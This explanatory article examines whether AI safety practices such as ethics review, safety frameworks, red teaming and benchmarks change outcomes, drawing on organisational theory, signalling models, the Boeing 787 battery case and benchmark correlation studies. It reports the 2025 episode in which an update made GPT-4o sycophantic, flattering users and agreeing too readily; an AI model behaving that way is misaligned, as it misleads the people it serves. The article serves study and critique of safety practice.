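# Safety rituals and ethics review in AI development: when formal process stands in for safety work

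## What is the worry about safety rituals in AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence convene review boards, test models before release, publish policies on dangerous capabilities and invite outsiders to examine their systems. Universities, funders and research conferences run their own reviews. Any such activity carried out in the name of safety or ethics is a safety practice, whether or not it reduces harm. A safety ritual is a safety practice that people perform regularly but that changes no design, decision or well-founded belief about risk. The worry is that many AI safety practices are rituals, and that they still reassure the public, regulators and the staff who perform them.

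Two episodes from 2025 illustrate the difference. The first involves Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which allowed them to engage in romantic roleplay with children. Global News, carrying a Reuters investigation, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it and, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office, has since called its inclusion an error. The right departments had taken part in the review, but they approved the document without fixing the fault.

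That spring, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with users looked good, so the company went ahead. As the software developer Willison (2025) complained, OpenAI had put the scores ahead of the testers' judgement. The review before the launch had failed, but the one afterwards led OpenAI to withdraw the update, call the launch the wrong decision and add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

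### The main safety practices

Ethics review is the assessment of a project's ethical and social risks before the project is funded, published or released. A university committee may do this for a research proposal, a conference for a submitted paper and a company board for a product.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. For example, once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the policy might require the developer to block requests for that help and protect the model from theft. These policies mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

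Pre-release evaluation means testing a model before the public can use it, often with fixed sets of questions or tasks. Red teaming is less scripted, and testers try to make the system misbehave, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. Developers summarise the results in a system card, a report published with the model that also describes its safeguards. In an outside assessment, a person or organisation that the developer does not employ examines its models or safety practices.

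Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, review research on such tools and find that they have clear benefits, including technical fixes and common standards that let developers coordinate. They also note a recurring complaint that toolkits are either too general to be useful or too rigid to fit a particular setting.

### Three roles of a safety activity

Researchers who study accidents in older industries have useful terms for sorting these practices. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) distinguish three roles. Direct safety work, which they call "ensurance", makes a system safer. Their example is an engineer who changes a design to perform a safety function in more than one way. An AI developer does direct safety work when it retrains a model to refuse requests for help with making a poison. Assessment means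 finding out how safe a system is, as when testers check whether a model can break into a computer network. Assurance means showing others that a system is safe, often people who had no part in building or testing it. A system card does this for customers, journalists and regulators.

One activity can fill several roles. Red teaming is assessment while the testers look for faults. It becomes assurance when the company announces that it has red-teamed the model, and it leads to direct safety work only if somebody repairs what the testers found. Assurance can also uncover problems. Rae and Alexander point out that an engineer who tries to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements may discover an ambiguity in the requirements or a bug in the design. But neither assessment nor assurance makes a system safer by itself. Regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates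 safety would equally have revealed danger. Where that assumption is wrong, people become more confident than the findings about real problems justify, which Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

### "Safety work" and "the safety of work"

In research on workplaces, *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) makes a related distinction between safety work, the activities in an organisation whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may help prevent injury. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, evidence that safety work was done comes to stand in for it.

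In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) explained that safety depends on the environment in which people work, their colleagues, how they do the task and the tools they have. Risk assessments, inductions and safety meetings affect these things only indirectly. A written method statement, for example, makes a building site safer only if workers read it, change what they do as a result, and remove a hazard by doing so. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

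Provan and Rae gave three reasons why organisations do so much of this work: to demonstrate safety to outsiders such as inspectors, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. None of these requires anyone to lie. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals on the job and found that they mainly did administrative, demonstrative and social tasks, often without being able to state an objective for them.

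Provan and Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but they found that specific evidence of when and how was missing. Rae and Provan add that an organisation that did no safety work could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not pursue its core business.

For AI, the counterpart to the safety of work is what a model does once people use it, and who can get hold of it. Writing a danger threshold into a safety framework is safety work. For it to protect anyone, staff must test for the capability, the test must detect it, executives must accept the result, and engineers must install a safeguard that works. Any of these steps can fail, including through decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its daily practice. The comparison with building sites is limited because a construction firm can count its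 injuries, while a developer worried about a catastrophe that has never happened has nothing to count. That makes it more tempting for the developer to count reviews and reports instead.

### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Before safety scientists entered the discussion, critics of technology companies had a harsher term for this, "ethics washing". It means using ethics statements or ethics bodies to gain reputation or avoid regulation without accepting real constraint. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner complained that both companies and governments treated ethics as the easy alternative to law. He described a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company acted, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6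 million people's health data without a legal basis.

The term spread in 2019 during a quarrel over the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, reported that 26 of the 52 experts who drafted the guidelines represented companies or their lobbying associations, and four were experts in ethics. The group had asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their proposals included autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry representatives pressed to have the term "red lines" removed, and it does not appear in the final text. In a newspaper article that Haggstrom (2019) quotes, Metzinger concluded that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". He still considered the guidelines the best document on the subject anywhere, which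 suggests that guidelines can improve on earlier ones and still help to postpone a law.

Critics of ethics washing soon drew criticism themselves. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that condemnation of ethics washing was starting to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy as a whole. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor, but adds that critics who cast AI as the villain flatter themselves, since people made these systems and want what they offer.

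Frontier developers talk far more about safety than ethics. Wilfley and colleagues searched 424 articles published on OpenAI's website up to July 2025 and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Word counts don't measure how a company behaves, but they help explain why people needed a second name for the suspicion.

Safetywashing means presenting work or an organisation as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing* to people who work on AI alignment, by analogy with greenwashing, although at least one researcher recalled hearing it in AI ethics circles as early as 2018. Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train a model to operate every piece of software with a programming interface and advertised this as the safest path to general intelligence. He thought that washing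 could be done in good faith and do some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels save the hotel money, but they probably also help the environment a little, and some of the managers who put them up may well care about it.

By 2023, "safetywashing" covered a wider range of conduct. It could describe a company that concentrates on whichever approach to safety suits its business, one that builds up a safety team and shows it to journalists while giving it little power, or one that says "safety" when it means that its chatbot is polite and unbiased. The last use drew an objection that applies to the label as a whole, because outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody has an agreed measure of whether a developer is approaching AI safety in the right way. A researcher who finds arguments about human extinction flimsy, and therefore works on biased medical software,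 is making AI safer by his own standards. Calling this safetywashing uses the word to attack anyone who prefers another approach.

The objection is a good one, and research on measurement partly supports it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety at all, describes the field as poorly defined and inconsistently measured. The charge of safetywashing is therefore strongest when a company falls short of a standard it set for itself.

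### Who holds the worry

People concerned with catastrophic risk want to know whether a safety practice would stop a dangerous model. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, published grades for nine AI companies. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The grades are based largely on public documents, and several of the seven reviewers were already known for their alarm about advanced AI. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls.

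Some critics focus on the harm AI products do to people now. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) discuss chatbots with human-like personalities. Companies treat the harm from emotional attachment to these chatbots as a malfunction or a user's mistake, and respond with technical adjustments and disclosures. Maeda and Buening argue that the product is meant to create attachment, because attachment keeps people engaged, so a better-behaved personality may deepen the harm. Their argument is conceptual and not based on measurement. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), an essay on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, argues more bluntly that companies hire ethicists to rubber-stamp projects but refuse any change that would slow development or affect profits.

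Some people also think that review takes a lot of time and effort but protects little. Provan and Rae report that some firms want to drop parts of their safety work to free time for activities they consider more useful. A similar dispute arose in AI when some safety researchers began to attach a questionnaire on catastrophic risk to their papers. Sceptics expected box-ticking and many safety claims from authors with nothing to say about safety. Defenders replied that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to refute.

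These groups agree more on the problem than on the solution. Maeda and Buening call for external monitoring, the institute's reviewers want firm commitments to pause, and people who object to the burden of review would rather have fewer procedures. A reform can therefore satisfy one group without easing another's concerns.

### What counts as a changed outcome

Much of the disagreement turns on what a safety practice is supposed to change. There are four possibilities:

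- a changed design, as when a developer retrains a model or removes a feature;
- a changed release decision, as when a company delays, restricts, withdraws or cancels a model;
- a changed pace of development, as when a company pauses training or slows the work on its next model;
- less harm to people.

OpenAI changed a release decision when it withdrew its sycophantic update. The new sycophancy tests are a change in procedure, which counts only if the tests later alter a model or a launch. Harm is the ultimate concern, but it is harder to observe than changes to designs, releases or pace, so most of the evidence concerns those three. Such evidence can show that a review had influence, but not that the influence was good, because some design changes make matters worse if Maeda and Buening are right.

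A safety test can be more than a ritual even if it doesn't change the developer's plans. Suppose a competent test correctly finds that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and the developer releases the model on schedule and unaltered. The test was still useful because the developer now has good grounds for a belief that was previously a guess. The way to judge such a practice is to ask whether anyone would have noticed a bad result and acted on it.

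## Why would a company keep safety procedures that change little?

Some tests take staff, money and time even though nobody would act on a bad result, and many organisations neither fix nor drop them. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives an explanation that sociologists still use, with examples from schools, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

### How decoupling works

Meyer and Rowan proposed that formal structures such as departments, rules and programmes also bring an organisation legitimacy. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations set them up to help coordinate work, but field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and that decisions were not carried out. Ideas about what a properly run organisation should have come from laws, courts, professions and public opinion, and outsiders reward an organisation for having these things without checking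 whether they work. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a firm needs no-smoking signs to escape a charge of negligence, and in the extreme case to stop the state from closing the building, whether or not anybody enforces them. Economic analyses that no one reads or believes can still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses as proof that they decided prudently.

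The structures then interfere with production. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a prescribed curriculum doesn't suit a class's pupils. Outsiders also make conflicting demands. In an AI company, a rule that testers must finish before a launch can conflict with the planned launch date.

Meyer and Rowan considered several direct ways to resolve a mismatch between the expected rules and the work, and found a drawback in each. An organisation that refuses the expected structures loses support. One that follows them rigidly has to cut itself off from the people it deals with, who soon lose patience. Admitting that the rules do not fit the work destroys the credibility they brought, and promising reform concedes that the present structure is flawed. So the organisation keeps both the structure and its usual way of working but separates them, which is called decoupling. Managers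 delegate the work to professionals and do not look closely. They leave goals vague and count activities, so that a hospital records treatments and ignores cure rates. Inspection becomes a formality, because a thorough one would expose the mismatch. An AI developer would be doing the same if it reported its red team's hours but never checked how many of the faults the team found were still in the released model.

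Meyer and Rowan expected procedures that change little to be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder for them to show that a school's graduate is defective. A frontier AI developer produces both kinds of output. Programmers can tell within minutes whether a model writes working code, but hardly anyone can tell whether its safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. The theory therefore predicts that the same company will control its product tightly and its safety work loosely, without anyone deciding that it should.

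A procedure can also fail to achieve its purpose even when staff follow it faithfully. In *Cultures of Compliance*, Langevoort observes that companies seem to copy compliance programmes from one another more because of pressure to conform than because of hard evidence about what works. He quotes an unusually candid compliance officer who knew his company had a large programme but added, "We just don't know if it works."

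### Audits and vague laws

Outside checks may fail to close these gaps because they can turn into rituals too. Power, in *The Audit Society*, describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined financial audits. He traces it to political demands for accountability and calls the results "rituals of verification". An auditor who cannot directly judge the work checks instead whether the organisation has a system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to keep records that an auditor can read. An auditor of an AI company might confirm that staff had followed every step of the safety framework. That would be useful to know, but it would give little protection if the framework set its danger thresholds in the wrong place. However, Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit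 society*, holds that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even add value.

Vague laws can produce rituals. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarizes her 1992 article, explains that employers had to work out for themselves what discrimination meant and how to measure their compliance. Edelman argued that they responded by setting up visible symbols of compliance, such as special offices and written rules. Some of these helped employees, but an employer could set up an office without changing how it hired. A law that required AI developers to take "appropriate" precautions without defining them would also leave developers to work out what the law meant and how to measure their compliance.

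### Why nobody has to act in bad faith

A safety procedure can fail to affect a release even when everyone does their job honestly. For example, a policy writer might draft a sensible rule, and a tester might run the prescribed tests carefully and report a worrying score. A manager then records that the tests took place, and an executive sees a completed checklist and approves the launch. No one was responsible for making sure that a bad score would reach the executive and change the decision.

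Good faith helps keep such an arrangement going. Meyer and Rowan point out that inspecting people's work implies that they may be incompetent or dishonest, which lowers morale. Colleagues therefore prefer to assume that everyone is doing their job properly, and accrediting bodies and boards of trustees often assume the same of the organisations they oversee. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". A safety team's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that its work has any effect, and a practice can be a ritual without anyone meaning to deceive.

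### Which practices should outsiders believe?

Decoupling pays because outsiders reward structures that they do not check. Economists have a simple model, known as signalling, of which practices deserve the reward. Suppose that a company earns a benefit B if it looks responsible. A practice costs c_s if the company is careful and c_u if it is careless. Each company adopts the practice if the cost is no greater than the benefit. The practice therefore tells the two apart only if

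c_s ≤ B < c_u.

Suppose B is 10 and writing a policy document costs either company 1. A binding stop rule, which forbids the release of a model that fails a danger test, costs the careful company 4 on average and the careless one 15. This difference could arise if a blocked release costs any company 20, and the careful company expects the rule to block one release in five while the careless company expects it to block three in four.

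| Practice | Careful company gains | Careless company gains | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Both |
| Binding stop rule | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Only the careful company |

Outsiders can't tell from a safety policy document whether the company that wrote it is careful or careless. Yet neither kind of company can safely drop the document, because a company without one would stand out as careless.

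The stop rule loses its value as a signal if a company can get out of it, so it matters who can change the rule and when. Suppose the careless company expects to be able to waive or rewrite the rule, at no cost, in a share q of the cases where it would block a release. Its expected cost falls to 15(1 − q), which is no more than 10 once q reaches one third. At that point the careless company gains by adopting the rule, and outsiders can no longer tell it from the careful one.

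A larger reward can also weaken the signal. If B rises to 20, the careless company adopts even a rule with no way out, for a net gain of 5. Outsiders then learn nothing from its having the rule, but the rule still blocks three in four of its releases. So a binding rule can protect people even when a company adopts it purely for show. Conversely, a measure can inform outsiders without by itself making a model safer. Publishing accident records, for example, may do little harm to a careful company and a great deal to a careless one, which lets outsiders tell them apart.

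In the model, each company knows whether it is careful or careless. But a careless company that sincerely believes it is careful will expect to lose 4 from a stop rule, adopt the rule in good faith, and discover the actual loss only when the rule starts blocking its releases. At that point it will be most tempted to decide that the rule was badly drafted.

### What AI companies stand to gain

For an AI company, the benefit B comes partly from recruitment, since researchers who worry about dangerous AI may prefer an employer that appears to share the worry. Meyer and Rowan held that approved structures also strengthen the commitment of people inside an organisation and make it easier to raise money, which matters to AI developers because they spend so heavily. Competition makes delays costly, because a company that delays a model alone may lose customers to a rival. Publishing a policy delays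 nothing, so competition favours practices that look responsible without affecting the release schedule.

Companies may also hope to forestall regulation. Wagner, who complained that ethics had become the easy alternative to law, also warned that a framework meant to go beyond existing legal rules can become an opportunity to ignore those rules. His example was the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be enforced in digital technology, since guidelines, unlike rights, give people no legal recourse when a company breaches them. The Commission did threaten stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, so on Wagner's reading the guidelines would become binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough. He would keep ethical frameworks,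 but wanted each one to state how it relates to existing law and what happens when the two conflict.

The EU has since passed an AI Act with binding duties for developers of the most powerful models, so voluntary ethics did not permanently prevent regulation. Wagner's argument is better read as a claim that voluntary ethics delays regulation and affects who writes its terms.

### The dispute of September 2026

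By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said in essays, in posts and at the United Nations that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) collected several explanations of what they had to gain.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought that the companies were courting investors before their stock-market listings, and that presenting themselves as the safest bet would keep out smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of threats to human survival draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the military use of AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, noted that the companies wanted to set the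 terms of their audits and choose the auditors, and were not asking for more oversight by that agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, which evaluates models for these companies, so he has a stake in how they arrange their audits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, feared that the talk would "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that it discovered the issue just before an election and a share sale, but it does not show that the company would accept rules it had not helped to shape. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that the company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. This reply is stronger because a pause is closer to the stop rule than to the policy document. But outsiders cannot easily tell how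 much OpenAI gave up by pausing, or whether it would have had to stop anyway.

Others thought the companies were both sincere and self-interested. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe said he believed many of the safety concerns were "very genuinely held". He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were commercially vulnerable, and that nobody should let the companies form a "safety cartel". Cheaper models that anyone can download and run, many of them Chinese, were by one estimate about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke of King's College London found the timing of the calls for a slower pace "very suspicious", but she too thought the companies had real safety worries.

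Some of the critics' theories conflict. Rules can keep out competitors only if they are binding, but Kokotajlo expects the talk to produce no binding rules. Caution can also hurt a company. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", so a company that repeats the warnings contradicts a government whose goodwill it needs. A warning can be true even if the company profits from it, so it is more useful to ask whether the company supports specific rules that would burden it as much as they burden its rivals.

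### The case for imperfect promises

Even if a company starts a practice for its reputation, the practice may later change what the company does. In *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) study "aspirational talk", in which an organisation describes itself in terms that its practice does not yet live up to. They had argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that such gaps between words and deeds can stimulate improvement in corporate social responsibility (CSR).

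Christensen and colleagues start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances do something as well as describe something. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise. What follows depends on the hearers, and they stress that the speaker cannot control it. Even a vague statement can turn into an obligation if enough people treat it as one. When the oil company BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", it attracted spoofs and increased the pressure on BP to give up fossil fuels. Executives are aware of this effect. One of the CSR professionals Lisa Koep interviewed in Britain, Ireland and the United States called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies. This is why*.

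An AI company that publishes a safety framework takes the same risk. An engineer who thinks a launch is premature can quote the company's own rule in a meeting, and a journalist can quote it afterwards. If critics punish every gap between promise and practice, a company is safest promising only what it already does.

Employees can also turn a procedure adopted for show into a real one. In a 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country, András Tilcsik described officials who adopted a formal budgeting method for appearance's sake but kept dividing the money in the old way. To keep up the appearance, the agency hired people trained in the formal method. These new employees believed in the method, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it in practice. If an AI company hires safety researchers to make its framework look credible, those researchers may likewise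 insist on applying it.

Tim Hallett, also in 2010, described a less comfortable case at an American primary school. The school had long professed accountability while teachers ran their classrooms as they liked. When a new principal enforced accountability, teachers lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work, and this caused turmoil. The two studies show that decoupling can reverse. But each covers only one public organisation, so they cannot show how often this happens, or whether it happens in private companies under heavy competition.

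Meyer and Rowan thought that people who commit to keeping up an organisation's formal appearance also commit to making the actual work succeed. They took no position on whether organisations that separate formal procedures from actual work serve society well. Rae and Provan add that organisations may need safety work to make sense of safety in an uncertain world, even where it prevents no injuries. A procedure that has never changed a decision may also be useful in an emergency, when it is too late to appoint a safety team and agree on who can halt a launch.

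### False comfort, lost talent and the evidence needed

The defence depends on somebody noticing the gap between words and practice, and decoupling works by hiding that gap. BP's slogan attracted pressure because anyone could see that the company still sold oil, but few people can see whether a developer acted on an internal test. If nobody notices that a procedure changes little, nobody presses the company to make it effective, and a legislator who believes that the company is managing the risk has less reason to pass a law.

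Procedures that change little can also waste the effort of people who might have made them work. A researcher who spends years on reports that change nothing could have worked on safeguards or campaigned from outside. Disappointment may then drive the most committed away. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company that had won sustainability awards, found that high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations and that some came to see the company's shortfalls as hypocrisy. The theoretical article *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) suggests that disengagement follows when managers keep repeating rhetoric that mainly persuades themselves. If that happened in an AI company, the first to lose heart would include the staff best placed to turn a paper commitment into practice, as newcomers did in the agency Tilcsik studied.

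Some developers have weakened their earlier safety pledges. A researcher could follow a single commitment for several years and record whether the company changed its practice to meet the commitment or reworded the commitment to fit its practice. If a company revises a threshold before any model comes near it, the change may reflect better knowledge, but loosening it just after a model has crossed it looks like an attempt to avoid the commitment. The researcher would also need comparable companies that made no such commitment, since safeguards might have improved everywhere for other reasons.

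An experiment could test whether announcements of safety testing give false comfort. One group of legislators or customers would read that a developer had tested its model, and another would also read what the tests could and could not have detected. If the first group were much more confident in the model and less inclined to support regulation, the announcement would be giving more reassurance than the tests justified.

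The loss of talent is harder to measure. Interviews with ethics staff can show whether their work changed a product, but not what they would have achieved elsewhere. Career records would help, especially those of people who left a safety team and went on to build safeguards or draft laws.

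## How much does an approval tell us?

The confidence a safety test justifies depends on how a dangerous system would have performed on it. A developer can run a test carefully and report the result honestly but still learn almost nothing if a dangerous model would also have passed.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander apply the term "probative blindness" to single activities, not to whole organisations or techniques. They set three conditions:

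- somebody carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time;
- somebody intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety;
- it did not change the beliefs about safety on which the organisation's decision makers acted.

A safety poster fails the second condition because its purpose isn't to learn something. A warning that managers believed but did nothing about fails the third. Taken literally, a thorough test that correctly confirms that a system is sound would fail the third condition too. In their case studies, however, Rae and Alexander counted an activity only if the documents linked it to a cause of an accident. They studied the battery failures on the Boeing 787, the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme.

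### The nail test on the Boeing 787's battery

Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries for the 787. An internal short circuit in one cell of such a battery can cause thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, tested what would happen to the other cells by driving a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged prototype. The punctured cell heated up and vented smoke, while the cells next to it grew warmer but did not vent.

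According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter from the American accident investigators, Boeing concluded from this test and the service record of a similar cell that a short circuit would produce some smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle, but no fire and no runaway in other cells. Boeing's certification plan therefore did not include a test of the worst effects of an internal short circuit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the plan in January 2007.

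Six years later, a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston. Another failed nine days later on a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. In both batteries, the runaway had spread from one cell to others.

GS Yuasa had tested the battery at a temperature typical of flight, well below its permitted maximum of 70°C, and without the electrical connections it would have on an aircraft. In March 2014 the NTSB drove nails into more batteries. At 70°C, the runaway spread to every cell. At the ordinary temperature with a ground wire attached, it stayed in one cell, but a strong current escaped through the wire and an electric arc welded the cell's case to the battery's. Neither test reproduced all the damage in the Boston battery. Japan's investigators, the JTSB, also named the unrealistic set-up as a possible reason the runaway had spread.

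Later checks did not correct the mistake. GS Yuasa scanned every finished battery for debris and wrinkles, but at too low a resolution to show either. Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the batteries, used GS Yuasa's figures in its analysis. Boeing relied on the Thales analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. Each approval made the battery look safer, but the evidence was still a few physical tests, with only one nail test properly documented. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the deficiency.

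Here the test did not reveal the fault. In other cases Rae and Alexander examined, people saw a warning sign and explained it away. On the Deepwater Horizon, pressure in the drill pipe kept rising during tests that required it to stay level. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", tried a different version of the test and declared the well sound. Uncertainty can also get lost when findings are reported to managers. The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia's wing were not highly confident in their findings, but mission managers took the analysis as confirmation that the damage was insignificant.

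Rae and Alexander worked backwards from known disasters, so their cases cannot show how common probative blindness is. Hindsight also makes an omission such as the missing ground wire look more obvious than it was in 2006.

### Calculating what a pass is worth

Suppose that a share p of the systems that arrive for review have a serious defect. The review stops a share d of the defective systems and wrongly stops a share f of the sound ones. The chance p′ that a system is defective after passing is then

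p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The top of the fraction is the share of all systems that are defective and pass. The bottom is the share of all systems that pass. The table shows the results of a weak review and a strong one for 1,000 systems, 200 of them defective.

| | Weak review (d = 5%, f = 1%) | Strong review (d = 80%, f = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems stopped | 10 | 160 |
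| Sound systems stopped | 8 | 80 |
| Systems approved | 982 | 760 |
| Defective systems among those approved | 190 | 40 |
| Chance that an approved system is defective (p′) | 19.3% | 5.3% |

If all we know is that a system passed the weak review, the estimated chance of a defect falls only slightly, from 20% to 19.3%. Passing the strong review lowers it to 5.3%, but that review also stops 80 sound systems. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a defect can do.

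The value of d depends on every step from the test to the decision. If testers find 80% of defects but managers explain away half the findings, d is only 40%.

Several approvals tell us more than one approval does only if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes. A second strong review would lower the 5.3% to 1.2% if its errors were independent of the first's. The figure would stay at 5.3% if the second reviewer accepted the first one's data and checked the paperwork, which is mostly how the 787's battery was reviewed.

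### What a record without refusals implies

Outsiders seldom know d, but they may know how many projects a review board has refused. If a board refuses a share r of projects and its reviews are independent, the chance that it approves 50 in a row is (1 − r)^50. This chance falls to 5% when r is 5.8%, so if a board has approved 50 projects in a row, its refusal rate is below 5.8% at 95% confidence.

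That also limits the share of defective projects the board can be refusing. If 20% of projects were defective, the board would refuse at most 5.8/20, or about 29%, of them, and only if it never refused a sound one. Even then, about 15% of the projects it approved would be defective. The strong review in the table would refuse 24% of projects and have about a one-in-a-million chance of approving 50 in a row, compared with about 40% for the weak review.

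The calculation is sensitive to p. If only 2% of projects were defective, a perfect board would still have a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row. A critic who points to a board's lack of refusals therefore needs some idea of how many bad projects it received. Researchers have obtained more direct evidence by sending review boards a fictitious study with a known defect and recording how they responded.

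### Conditions and deterrence

Counting refusals can miss a board's influence, because a board may approve a project on condition that its authors remove a feature, collect less data or restrict access to the result. If it approved all 50 projects but required substantial changes to 15, its record of no refusals would be misleading. However, the conditions also need checking. Authors can add a paragraph about risks without changing the project, and a required safeguard protects nobody if they never build it.

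A review can also deter people from submitting bad projects, which lowers p in the formula. If deterrence reduced the share of defective projects from 20% to 5%, only 4.8% of the projects approved by even the weak review would be defective. That is slightly better than the strong review achieves without deterrence.

But a review deters bad projects only if people expect it to stop them, and teams that have watched 50 projects pass may stop worrying about it. It can also deter sound projects when teams dread the paperwork. The approval record alone can't show whether a board deters bad projects or overlooks them. To test for deterrence, a researcher could compare the projects people proposed before and after review became compulsory, or ask teams which plans they dropped or changed because of it.

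### What safety benchmarks measure

AI developers often run fixed tests called benchmarks on their models. A good score is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have scored worse. In 2024, Ren and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense into one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results.

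They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the results selected here, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
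|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally relevant | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

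Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. A company could therefore report better safety scores by training a larger model, without doing any particular safety work. The improvement might still be real, since users benefit if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that training larger models won't solve on its own. More capable models did worse on some measures, including sycophancy and knowledge useful for weapons, so averaging the "safety" scores could hide a growing danger.

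In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. For bias and refusal, correlations between benchmarks were frequently near or below zero. In one comparison, scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than subject did.

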